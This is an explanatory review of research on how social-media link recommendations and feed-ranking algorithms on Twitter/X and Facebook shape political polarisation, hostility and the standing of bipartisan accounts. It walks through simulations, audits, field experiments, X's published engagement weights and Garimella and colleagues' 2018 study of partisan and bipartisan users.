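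The model extends one from *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (Santos, Lelkes and Levin, 2021), which recommended links based only on shared contacts and so corresponds to ρ = 0. This alone polarised users, even though none of them were trying to avoid disagreement. Users who shared many contacts became linked, forming tight-knit communities that could each keep their own opinions. In a version where some users moved towards the views of opponents they met and others moved away from them, linking users with few shared contacts made opinions more moderate. In an article for the UvA Institute for Advanced Study, the three researchers invited work on recommendations that would curb polarisation while still being useful and likely to be followed. Recommending random strangers would probably be neither useful nor likely to be followed.

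Friend-of-friend suggestions also fragmented the network in a model with different rules, described in Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026), *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*. Users hold one of two opinions. At each step, one user either copies a random contact's opinion or replaces a contact with someone who agrees with them. When the replacement could come from anywhere, frequent replacement split the network into two main groups. When it had to be a contact of a contact, the network broke into many small groups. In the most tightly clustered networks, which had 100 users, these groups most often had about eight members. Some users also lost all their contacts, partly because the model forces users to replace contacts, and the link a user drops may be the other person's last one.

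Other simulations have had mixed results. In *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization*, Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet (2021) started from real Twitter networks and simulated how they would evolve under several well-known recommendation methods. Polarisation could increase or decrease, depending on the method.

### Suggesting accounts or showing their posts

A platform can show Ann more of Frank's posts by suggesting that she follow him or by putting his posts directly in her feed. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, compared these options using 100 agents controlled by language models. At each of 200 steps, one agent wrote a post about remote work, and the agents who received it could change their opinions, which ran from −1 to 1.

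The agents had about five contacts each, or about 250 links in total. In the account version, the software added 200 links before the discussion began. In the content version, it showed each post to four extra agents and left the network unchanged. Both versions chose the agents either by shared contacts or by a score combining closeness in the network with similarity of opinion.

Polarisation, measured here as the variance of opinions, averaged 0.64 without recommendations. The maximum is 1, when half the agents are at each extreme. All four kinds of recommendation raised it, by between 0.05 and 0.12 over ten runs. New links based on shared contacts raised it least (interval 0.013 to 0.095), and extra posts chosen partly by opinion raised it most (0.044 to 0.206). These intervals are wide and overlap, so the experiment provides little evidence that one raises polarisation more than the other.

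Recommendations also gave the agents more to read. The researchers tested this by stopping each run with recommendations once it reached the baseline's total number of exposures, which took about 113 steps on average. The differences shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08, so some of the original rise came from the amount of contact rather than from who was in contact. The experiment did not include a comparison with 200 random links, which would have helped to separate the two effects. Adding a very large number of links or exposures sometimes left polarisation lower than adding a moderate number, possibly because more posts reached agents who disagreed.

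The result also depends on how the language models behave. In separate tests of three models, agents that read a post from the other side moved further towards their own side in 27 to 40 per cent of cases. If people react this way less often, the same recommendations could have a smaller effect, or even bring opinions closer together. The agents also had no memory of earlier posts and could not turn down a suggested link.

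### What happened when Twitter suggested accounts

Twitter launched Who to Follow on 30 July 2010 and gave it to all users within about a week. Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, compared the four weeks before and after the launch. New follows rose by 22 per cent, from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. Twitter released no other major product at the time, so the suggestions probably caused most of the rise, though some users might have followed the same accounts later anyway.

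The share of new follows that closed a triangle, by linking people with a shared contact, rose from 72 to 75 per cent. Nearly all suggestions closed a triangle, but most follows already did before the feature existed, so the share had little room to rise. The median number of triangles closed by each new follow rose more clearly, from five to seven. Suggestions therefore favoured people with several shared contacts, as the models assume.

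Recommendations also favoured popular accounts, which the models mostly leave out. Accounts with over 100,000 followers began gaining new followers about 50 per cent faster, compared with roughly 15 per cent for accounts with fewer than 10,000. This is partly because an account with many followers is a friend of a friend to many people. Users were also more willing to accept suggestions of popular accounts. In data from October 2015, they followed the most popular suggested accounts at more than three times the average rate.

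Su and colleagues didn't measure political leaning, so their study can't show whether the extra follows divided the parties. A popular account might belong to a partisan senator or to a footballer with fans in both parties. Four weeks may also be too short to show lasting effects. In simulations reported in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), friend-of-friend suggestions at first spread contacts more evenly among users but could make the distribution much less equal in the long run. The effects could also continue after the suggestions stopped, because the links they had created influenced whom users met next.

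### An audit of political follows

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) examined the political leaning of Twitter's account suggestions during the 2022 midterm elections in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*. They created 20 accounts, each of which began by following one candidate in one of five close Senate races. Ten of the accounts then followed everyone that Who to Follow suggested, apart from paid promotions. The other ten ignored the suggestions and followed people their existing contacts had reposted. For comparison, the researchers looked at 928 real followers of the same candidates.

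The table shows what percentage of the accounts they followed leaned towards the first candidate's party.

| First candidate followed | Accepted Twitter's suggestions | Real followers | Followed reposted accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 20% | 43% | 79% |
| Democrat | 41% | 47% | 51% |

Accepting Twitter's suggestions led to the least one-sided networks for both parties, and following reposted accounts led to the most one-sided. This fits the earlier evidence that reposts split sharply by party. It also suggests that Twitter's software was less partisan than the choices of existing users, at least for new accounts that only followed others.

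The suggested accounts were nevertheless closely connected to each other. About 18 per cent of all possible follows among them existed, compared with 7 to 13 per cent among the reposted accounts, and more of the follows were mutual. Santos, Lelkes and Levin's model predicts such tight-knit communities and predicts that they can hold on to opposing opinions. The communities in the audit were tight-knit but not politically uniform. Measures based only on the density of links could have classed them as echo chambers.

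Accounts that weren't Republican could be neutral as well as Democratic. Duskin and colleagues labelled an account neutral if it reposted no political material or divided its reposts between the sides, so an account that posted only recipes would count as neutral. In two cases, though, an account that started with a Republican ended up following more left-leaning than right-leaning accounts. The audit doesn't show why the suggestions were so mixed. Popularity may be part of the reason, since the suggested accounts typically had hundreds of thousands of followers, compared with 20,000 to 30,000 for the reposted ones.

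Each group had five accounts, and one of the 20 was suspended during the audit, so a few early suggestions could have affected the averages considerably. The test accounts also never liked or reposted anything, so the software had less information about them than it would have about an active user. Twitter has since changed its recommendations and restricted researchers' access to its data, so nobody can repeat the audit in the same form.

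*Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommendation systems, found no consistent relationship between these systems and polarisation. The evidence was strongest for effects on what people see and weaker for effects on their attitudes.

### Acceptance and replacement

In Dantas Franco and colleagues' model, users accept every suggestion. Real users accept only some, and Su and colleagues' results show that they choose partly by popularity. Party probably matters too, since users in the follow-back experiments were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account from their own side.

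With both exponents at 3, Frank had an 18 per cent chance of being suggested to Ann. If she had the same preference, accepting Dev and Ella three times as readily as Frank, he would make up only about 7 per cent of her new contacts. Selective users would be most likely to refuse the links that hold the simulated network together. The audit accounts were not selective either. The real followers, who could choose, had more one-sided networks, but they may have differed in other ways and had probably found many of the accounts they followed without suggestions.

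The assumption that each new link must replace an old one may matter even more. On X or Instagram, a user can follow a new account without dropping an old one, and a network that only gains links can't break into pieces. The fragmentation in these models therefore depends on users losing contacts. Su and colleagues' data can't show whether new follows displaced old ones on Twitter, because the data include only links that still existed in August 2011. It's also doubtful that users drop contacts at random, given the earlier evidence on whom people unfollow.

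A platform could test both assumptions by varying its suggestions at random, then recording which ones users accept and whom they later unfollow. *Recommendation systems on social networks* (Su, 2018) describes a randomised experiment on Who to Follow that drastically changed individual users' networks, so such tests are feasible. They would still miss replacement that happens without an unfollow. If Ann adds Frank to the 500 accounts she already follows and spends no more time reading, his posts take the place of someone else's, and the ranking of her feed largely determines whose.

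## How feed ranking selects political content

When Ann opens X, its software chooses about 35 posts for her feed from a few thousand. It does this in five steps, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X published in August 2026.

### From candidate posts to a finished feed

1. The software collects candidates. One source holds recent posts from accounts Ann follows. Another searches the rest of X for posts likely to interest her, using her recent activity and a longer-term profile that the model has learned.
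2. A neural network makes about sixty predictions for each candidate. Besides the probabilities of likes, replies and other actions, it estimates how many seconds Ann will spend looking at the post.
3. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It adjusts the total. An author's second post keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third 43.75 per cent, so one busy account can't fill the feed. Posts from accounts that Ann doesn't follow keep 75 per cent, and so do replies and reposts from accounts she does follow. The software can also lift one post from a small account to about fifteenth place, and it favours variety among the highest-scoring posts.
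5. It picks 50 posts, removes any that break X's visibility rules and shows 35. The rules are stricter for strangers' posts than for posts from accounts Ann follows.

None of the predicted actions is specifically political. But if Ann often replies to posts about gun control, the model will predict more replies from her to such posts, and her feed will probably contain more of them.

In the August code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying a link 20 and a report −234. The weights apply to the probability that a particular reader will act, not to the number of people who already have, so some users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights because their probabilities are so small that they would otherwise hardly affect the score.

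Replies counted for even more in 2023, when Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* A like was worth half a repost and a reply was worth 27 reposts, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. That gave a reply 54 times the weight of a like, compared with ten times in August 2026. The comparison is rough because the models that make the predictions have also changed.

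### How a heavy weight on replies changes the order

Suppose two posts are competing for the next place in Ann's feed. Ella, whom Ann follows, has posted about the local library's new opening hours. A stranger has posted that everyone in Ann's party hates the country. The table combines invented probabilities with the August weights. The weight for marking a post "not interested" comes from Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on later changes to the code.

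| Predicted action | Weight | Ella's post | Stranger's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 1% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 6% |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Weighted sum | | 0.150 | 0.219 |
| Final score (stranger's × 0.75) | | 0.150 | 0.164 |

The feed shows the stranger's post first, although Ann is 20 times as likely to like Ella's. Nearly all of the stranger's positive score comes from the 6 per cent chance of a reply, and an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. If a reply had the same weight as a like, Ella's post would score 0.105 and the stranger's would score below zero.

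Even a small chance of a negative reaction can also change the order. If the chance that Ann marks the stranger's post "not interested" were 0.4 per cent, its final score would drop to 0.099 and Ella's post would go first. If a reader argues with such posts but never dismisses, mutes or blocks anyone, the software has plenty of evidence that she will reply but very little that she would rather not see them.

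### Agreement and hostility

A hostile post from the other party makes a user's feed more hostile but less one-sided. These are different problems, though people often treat them as the same. A feed of ten Democrats calmly explaining a bill is one-sided but not hostile. Replacing five of them with Republicans who call Democrats traitors would split the feed evenly between the parties and make it much more hostile. A Democrat who calls Republicans traitors makes a Democrat's feed both more hostile and more one-sided. Researchers therefore have to record both who wrote a post and whom it attacks.

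Research on Facebook has often concentrated on one-sidedness. To find out why a user reads mostly one side's news, researchers can compare what the user's friends share, what the feed shows and what the user clicks. Suppose Ann's friends share 100 news links, 30 of them from conservative outlets. The feed shows her 50 of the links, 12 of them conservative, and she clicks on ten, one of them conservative. Her choice of friends affects the initial conservative share of 30 per cent, ranking lowers it to 24 per cent, and her clicks lower it to 10 per cent.

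Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic concluded in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015) that users' own choices did more than feed ranking to limit contact with the other side, as Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues note in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2025). Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues did not reach the same conclusion in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), which covers the 2020 election. Liberal and conservative audiences differed more in the news the feed showed them than in the news it could have shown them, and differed most in the news they engaged with.

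Facebook changed its ranking several times between the two studies, so both conclusions could be right for their period. Responsibility is also hard to divide between users and software, because the ranking learns from earlier clicks. If Ann ignored Fox News links last year, the feed may show her fewer this year. The missing links would then be counted as an effect of the ranking, although her own choices trained it. The three stages show where the other side's news drops out, but they don't fully explain why.

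Fraxanet and colleagues studied how Americans engaged with links to 1,231 news sites on Facebook from 2017 to 2020. They found two periods in which the gap between liberals' and conservatives' news widened and the quality of the news fell. Engagement rose in the first period but fell in the second, even though the gap was widening. Each shift came at about the time of a major update to Facebook's feed, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the updates caused the shifts. The data also leave out links that few people shared.

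### An audit of hostility on Twitter

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured both one-sidedness and hostility. In February 2023, they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown. They also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. This chronological feed reflects whom people choose to follow, so a difference between the two feeds shows the ranking's effect beyond those choices.

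Participants then read the posts from both feeds in random order. For each one, they said what emotions the author expressed, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If a post was political, they also judged its leaning, whether it expressed hostility towards the author's opponents, and whether it changed how they felt about each side.

The ranking selected posts that were more partisan and more hostile, both by a fairly small 0.24 standard deviations. The standard deviation here measures how much posts in the chronological feeds varied. Political posts in the ranked feed expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger and made readers angrier by 0.37. After reading posts from the ranked feed, readers felt worse about the other side by 0.17 standard deviations and slightly better about their own by 0.08.

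People's judgements of hostility may depend on their politics, since they notice insults to their own party more easily. Milli and colleagues therefore also used the language model GPT-4 to rate the posts, and the results were broadly similar. GPT-4 has its own biases and could use only the text of each post, but it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the readers.

The participants were younger than the average Twitter user and more likely to be Democrats. They also rated about 20 posts in a row, whereas people normally scroll past much of what they see. The participants gave their immediate reactions to each post, so the results can't show whether anyone felt differently about the other party a week later.

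Participants liked the ranked feed slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political posts they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the platform, so time spent is a poor guide to whether people want the political posts in a feed.

### Ranking by what users say they want

A platform could instead rank posts by whether users say they want to see them. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each of a participant's 20 or so posts as 1 if the participant wanted posts like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. They made a new feed from the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random. If Ann said yes to seven posts and was indifferent to six, her feed would contain the seven and three of the six, chosen at random.

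This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it removed posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A Democrat would have seen fewer Republicans calling Democrats traitors, but roughly as many posts calling Republicans traitors. The new feed may therefore have been more of an echo chamber than Twitter's. The researchers also found no sign that it was better than Twitter's for people's feelings about the two parties.

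They then changed only how the software broke ties, so that it picked posts without hostility first instead of choosing at random. For Ann, this would affect only which three of the six posts she was indifferent to appeared in her feed. The revised feed had much less hostility towards the other side than either of Twitter's feeds, and it did not increase the amount of material from the reader's own side. Asking users what they want therefore doesn't have to produce the echo-chamber effect.

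The simulation chose from only about 20 posts per person, and about half of those came from the engagement ranking. People might want to read polite posts from the other party if a platform offered them, but this pool may have contained few. Nobody used the new feed, so the study can't show how much engagement a platform would lose by adopting it.

### Replies and personal values

In the example of Ann's feed, the stranger's post succeeds because people reply to things that annoy them. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern among 715 active X users in the United States. They collected the data in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party.

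Each participant filled in a psychological questionnaire about 19 values, including humility, tolerance and hedonism. A browser extension collected the participant's For You and Following feeds. The researchers labelled the values expressed in the posts and compared them with the participant's answers. Suppose Ann cares a lot about nature and very little about tradition. If the algorithm is more likely to promote posts about tradition than about nature, its ranking conflicts with her values.

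The accounts people followed on X generally matched their values, but the posts the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with those values. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, but they often went to posts that clashed with the user's values. The researchers argue that the algorithm learned more from these replies than from the much more common likes, and so kept showing people the kind of posts they argued with.

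The conflict was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, the researchers report in *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, an article for general readers in Fast Company Middle East. They attribute the difference to replies, because Democrats disagreed more strongly with the posts they replied to. Ziv Epstein was more cautious, telling 404 Media that X might simply contain more right-wing material.

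The party difference may also come from the values that the algorithm promoted. It was most likely to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about people far away, caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature. If the Democrats in the study cared less about tradition and more about nature than the Republicans did, promoting the same values to everyone would have produced a party difference even without any feedback from replies. Both explanations may be partly right, because the study was observational and did not test the effect of reducing the weight of replies for some users.

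A clash of values is also different from political hostility. A post about a church's Christmas service may conflict with a reader's values without insulting anyone, and an attack on the other party may match those values. The study supports the idea that people reply to posts they disagree with, but it doesn't measure how much abuse they saw.

Several of the same researchers developed a way to rank feeds by values that users choose (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*). According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Epstein doesn't consider this a complete solution, because a feed that matches a person's values could end up repeating that person's tastes. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences had much the same problem.

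### X's change to the weight of replies

X did not formally respond to the study, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, posted on 18 August 2026 that the study's finding was "no longer true". Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reproduces the post. Bier agreed that angry replies had been causing people to see more infuriating posts. He said that X had given its reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts in July, and that this had cut such material to about a tenth of its previous level. He did not say how X had measured the reduction.

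The published code contains a change like this, though it is smaller than "15x" suggests. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, when two users follow each other, the software adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts, making it 20, or four times as large. If Ann and Ella follow each other, Ella's post in the earlier example scores 0.30 instead of 0.15 and ranks above the stranger's.

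The stranger's post still scores 0.164, because the change raises the scores of friends' posts without changing the weight of angry replies to strangers. A user with many talkative friends could therefore see much less of the stranger, while a user who follows mainly newspapers and politicians, few of whom follow back, might notice little difference. The bonus also applies when a friend's post is the infuriating one. Mosleh and colleagues found in experiments that people follow back their own side more often, so the change could make feeds less hostile, which is the only effect Bier's statement covers, but also more one-sided.

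By December, X had also added labels for posts that seem designed to attract replies. According to Mick, X says that predicted replies no longer count towards the score of a labelled post, but Mick could not confirm from the public code that this was already in effect. Even if it is, a sincere post that makes half its readers furious might not be labelled, because it wasn't designed to attract replies.

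### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The audits by Milli, Epstein and their colleagues compared feeds without changing what people saw. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) assigned people to a feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 and measured their opinions afterwards.

The researchers recruited active X users in the United States through the survey company YouGov. About 76 per cent already used the algorithmic For You feed, and the rest had chosen the Following feed, which was then chronological. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it, which did not require X's cooperation. They could then measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off by comparing users who changed feeds with users who started on the same feed and kept it. In all, 4,965 people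 completed the final survey, 1,206 of whom had started on the chronological feed.

Turning on the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25). This measure relies on people's answers about how they used X, not on activity recorded by the platform. The table shows some of the results for people who started on the chronological feed.

| After seven weeks | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed |
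|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

People who switched the algorithm on were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right. The researchers combined the questions partly because testing many opinions separately makes a chance finding more likely.

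Neither affective polarisation nor people's attachment to a party changed detectably. A measure combining the two moved by only −0.004 standard deviations. The algorithm therefore made X more engaging and changed some opinions without making people noticeably colder towards the other party. Milli and colleagues found that participants felt worse about the other side after reading posts from the ranked feed, but those participants answered straight after reading each post, and such reactions may fade. General feelings about the parties may also be too stable to change much in seven weeks, although experiments that redesigned the feed have shifted them.

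The algorithm may still have affected ideological polarisation. The shift to the right seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. If so, the parties' opinions moved further apart even though the gap in warmth stayed the same. The sample was too small to test the difference between the groups reliably.

### What the algorithm promoted

Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts made up 32.0 and 33.0 per cent. The algorithm changed the mix of sources more than the political balance. News organisations' share of posts fell from 26.7 per cent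 in the chronological feed to 11.3 per cent in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent.

Conservative material rose from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent of political posts for Democrats, making their feeds slightly less one-sided, and from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent for Republicans and independents. Among activists' posts, however, the algorithm favoured the reader's own side in both groups. A Democrat might therefore have seen more conservative posts overall, more posts from liberal activists and fewer newspaper articles. The feed's average leaning would not show most of these changes.

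The study doesn't show why X favoured conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the preferences of the platform's owner may have played a part. They also cite earlier research which found that Twitter's feed favoured right-wing material after the company introduced its algorithm in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought it. An engagement formula could favour conservative posts without instructions from anyone if those posts attracted more of the reactions it rewards.

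### Why switching the algorithm off changed so little

People who switched the algorithm off did not move back to the left, and none of the political measures changed significantly. Their reported engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5 per cent level. A small sample probably does not explain these results, since this half of the experiment had about three times as many participants as the other.

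Among the 2,387 participants whose followed accounts the researchers could check, those who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones. Switching the algorithm off did not change the kinds of accounts people followed. Anyone who had found and followed an activist through the For You feed would still see that activist's posts in the chronological feed.

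Gauthier and colleagues checked this by looking at what the chronological feed would contain for people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic one. It had 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting, an increase of 9 percentage points. The two groups' feeds did not differ in this way before the experiment, which makes it more likely that the new follows caused the difference. Only a small part of the sample supplied this information, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

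The explanation also fits the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, in which switching to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes. But people who had chosen the chronological feed on X were slightly older than those who accepted the default, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for news. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for personality or a wish for control over the feed, which may also differ between the groups. They also didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people, which would have tested directly whether its effects persist.

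If new follows spread the algorithm's influence to the chronological feed, that feed is not a neutral baseline for judging the ranking. Milli and colleagues compared the two feeds of existing Twitter users, and earlier rankings had probably influenced whom those users followed. The comparison would then miss the part of the ranking's effect that had already reached both feeds.

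## The 2018 Twitter study that named the price of bipartisanship

Users' choices and feed ranking could each disadvantage people who share news from both political sides. Garimella and colleagues looked for this in Twitter data from 2009 to 2016 by comparing accounts that mostly shared one side's news with accounts that shared a mixture.

### Ten collections of posts

The researchers used ten datasets, five political and five not. The political ones differ in how people qualified for them.

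| Dataset | Event or activity | Users | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obamacare | Supreme Court ruling on insurance subsidies, June 2015 | 8,773 | 39 million |
| Gun control | Democratic filibuster, June 2016 | 7,506 | 19 million |
| Abortion | Supreme Court ruling on Texas restrictions, June 2016 | 3,995 | 34 million |
| Combined | Presidential election, November 2016 | 6,391 | 19 million |
| Large | Reposting candidates for president or vice-president, 2009–2016 | 676,996 | 2.6 billion |

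The gun-control dataset was limited to users who posted about gun control at least five times in the week around the filibuster. The researchers then downloaded those users' other posts, on any subject, which gave them about 2,500 posts each from 7,506 people. The large dataset covers people who had reposted a candidate at least five times.

The non-political datasets cover people who used hashtags such as #gameofthrones, #foodporn and #tbt ("throwback Thursday") in June 2016. They provide a check on the method, because finding two political camps among these users would probably have meant the method was flawed.

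For each dataset, the researchers mapped who followed whom among its users. To remove bots, they left out accounts less than a year old and those with unusually high or low numbers of daily posts, followers or accounts followed.

The large dataset came from *A Long-Term Analysis of Polarization on Twitter*, for which two researchers downloaded each user's 3,200 most recent posts in December 2016. Someone who posts 20 times a day reaches that limit in about five months, so the busiest users' posts probably come mostly from 2016. The 2018 version of the dataset has about 3,800 posts per user, so the researchers presumably added some. The earlier study found that users' follows, reposts and hashtags became 10 to 20 per cent more one-sided between 2009 and 2016. Because the 2018 study pools these years, it can't show whether the price of bipartisanship rose over that period.

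### Scoring what users share and receive

It is hard to judge the politics of a short post automatically, so Garimella and colleagues scored only posts that linked to news sites. They used existing leaning scores for the 500 news domains most shared on Facebook. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic had calculated these scores in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* from the declared politics of the people who shared each site's stories. On their scale from −1 to 1, Fox News scored 0.80 and the Huffington Post −0.65, or 0.90 and about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores describe a site's audience and don't directly measure the slant of its reporting.

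Each user then has two scores. The production score is the average leaning of the news links the user posts. The consumption score is the average leaning of the news links posted by everyone the user follows. Including everyone, not just news outlets, makes a difference because in earlier research that Garimella and colleagues cite, 90 per cent of Twitter users followed news outlets of only one leaning but received a wider range through their friends' reposts.

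Under the study's definition, an echo chamber exists to the extent that the two scores agree. The scores were strongly correlated in the political datasets, where users fell into a liberal and a conservative group, but weakly or not at all in the non-political ones. A separate measure of leaning, based on the politicians each person followed, divided the political users along the same lines. Few people had extreme scores, though, and the typical member of each group was some way from the end of the scale.

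Reposting could explain some of the agreement, since a link that a user receives and then reposts counts towards both scores. But it probably doesn't explain all of it, because people who post about *Game of Thrones* presumably repost their contacts too, and their scores hardly matched.

### Who counts as partisan

The study separates partisan from bipartisan accounts with a threshold, δ. An account with production score p is δ-partisan if

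min(p, 1 − p) ≤ δ

An account is δ-partisan if its production score is within δ of either end of the scale. A δ-gatekeeper is a δ-partisan account whose consumption score, c, is more than δ from both ends, so that min(c, 1 − c) > δ.

Suppose Grace posts ten news links, eight to a site that scores 0.1 and two to a site that scores 0.9. Her production score is (8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9) / 10, or 0.26. She is partisan at a threshold of 0.3 but bipartisan at 0.25. If the links she receives average 0.45, she is also a gatekeeper at 0.3.

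A fifth of Grace's links go to a conservative site, so she shares some of the other side's news with her followers, although the word "gatekeeper" suggests that she keeps it from them. A gatekeeper may also receive little news from the other side. In *Political echo chambers in social media*, Gionis (2017), one of the researchers, gives the example of a user with a production score of 0.1 and a consumption score of 0.15, who receives mostly liberal news but is a gatekeeper when δ is 0.1.

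The published comparisons used less strict thresholds, from 0.20 to 0.45 in steps of 0.05. Garimella and colleagues reported a difference between groups only if it was significant at p < 0.001 for at least four of the six thresholds in most datasets, so the findings don't depend on a single choice of δ.

### Measuring position and approval

The study measured centrality with PageRank, which Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. Each account in effect divides its score equally among the accounts it follows, so an account scores higher if it has many followers, and if those followers have high scores and follow few others. An account with a score of 0.01 that follows ten others passes 0.001 to each, but would pass only 0.00001 to each if it followed 1,000. Every account also receives a small amount regardless of who follows it, and the calculation repeats until the scores settle.

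Garimella and colleagues interpret a high PageRank as a better chance of spreading content to the community. PageRank may also have affected reach directly, because the recommendation code X published before its 2026 rewrite includes a program that uses PageRank to calculate a user's reputation.

The clustering coefficient measures how closely an account's contacts are connected to each other. If an account has d contacts and T pairs of them are linked, the coefficient is

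2T / (d(d − 1))

The study ignored the direction of follows for this calculation. Suppose Grace's four contacts are two Democrats who follow each other and two Republicans who follow each other. Two of the six possible pairs among them are linked, so her coefficient is 2/6, or 0.33. If all four followed each other, it would be 1.

Having contacts in both camps tends to lower an account's clustering coefficient, because people in opposite camps seldom follow each other. Garimella and colleagues count weaker ties to a community as part of the price of bipartisanship, but a low coefficient can also mean that an account connects two communities, so it is weaker evidence of a loss than a lower PageRank or fewer reposts.

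The study measured approval in two ways, for both reposts and likes. An account's repost rate is the share of its posts that were reposted at least once, and its repost volume is the median number of reposts per post. If five posts receive 0, 0, 0, 2 and 300 reposts, the rate is 40 per cent and the volume is zero. One viral post hardly affects either measure.

These figures cover everything each account posted, including non-political posts about subjects such as football and the weather. They can show that bipartisan accounts received less approval overall, but not that their followers ignored the links to the other side's news.

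### What partisan accounts had more of

The table shows how partisans compared with bipartisans and how gatekeepers compared with other users.

| Measure | Partisans | Gatekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank | Higher | Higher |
| Clustering coefficient | Higher | Lower |
| Links in the dataset's follower network | More | More |
| Repost rate and volume | Higher | No consistent difference |
| Like rate and volume | Higher | No consistent difference |
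| Total followers on Twitter | No consistent difference | No consistent difference |
| Accounts followed, posts and account age | No consistent difference | No consistent difference |

Partisan accounts were more central in the network, had more tightly connected contacts and received more approval than bipartisan accounts. The difference in repost rate was smaller than the differences in network position. Garimella and colleagues don't give a single figure for the price of bipartisanship, such as the number of reposts a bipartisan account loses. The large dataset has nearly 677,000 users, so even a very small difference could be statistically significant. The table therefore doesn't show how much being bipartisan would matter to a user.

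The table has separate rows for links in the dataset's network and total Twitter followers. The network contains only people who qualified for the dataset, while the total includes everyone who follows the account. Suppose Grace and a more partisan user each have 2,000 followers. The gun-control network's 7,506 users include 300 of the partisan's followers but only 100 of Grace's, whose others may be colleagues, neighbours and people who share her interest in tomatoes. The partisan is better connected in that network, although both have the same number of followers on Twitter.

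The price of bipartisanship that Garimella and colleagues measured was therefore a weaker position among politically active users and less approval, not a smaller audience. The follower counts don't support the warning in Science News' *For popularity on Twitter, partisanship pays* that posting more moderately might leave readers with fewer followers. They also don't prove that the two groups had equally large audiences, because a real difference could have been too inconsistent to pass the test, and the bot filter had already removed accounts with extreme numbers of followers.

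How much the price of bipartisanship matters depends on what the account is for. A campaigner who wants activists to spread a message needs a good position in their network. A local reporter whose readers care mainly about schools could, without losing anything, look marginal in a network of people who had all posted repeatedly about gun control.

### Gatekeepers

Gatekeepers were also more central than other users, but their contacts were less closely connected to one another. Garimella and colleagues expected this, since a gatekeeper's contacts in one camp seldom follow those in the other. Gatekeepers leaned less strongly to one side in the politicians they followed. The results were almost identical when the researchers instead defined gatekeepers as accounts that received content with a wide range of leanings but shared content with a narrow range.

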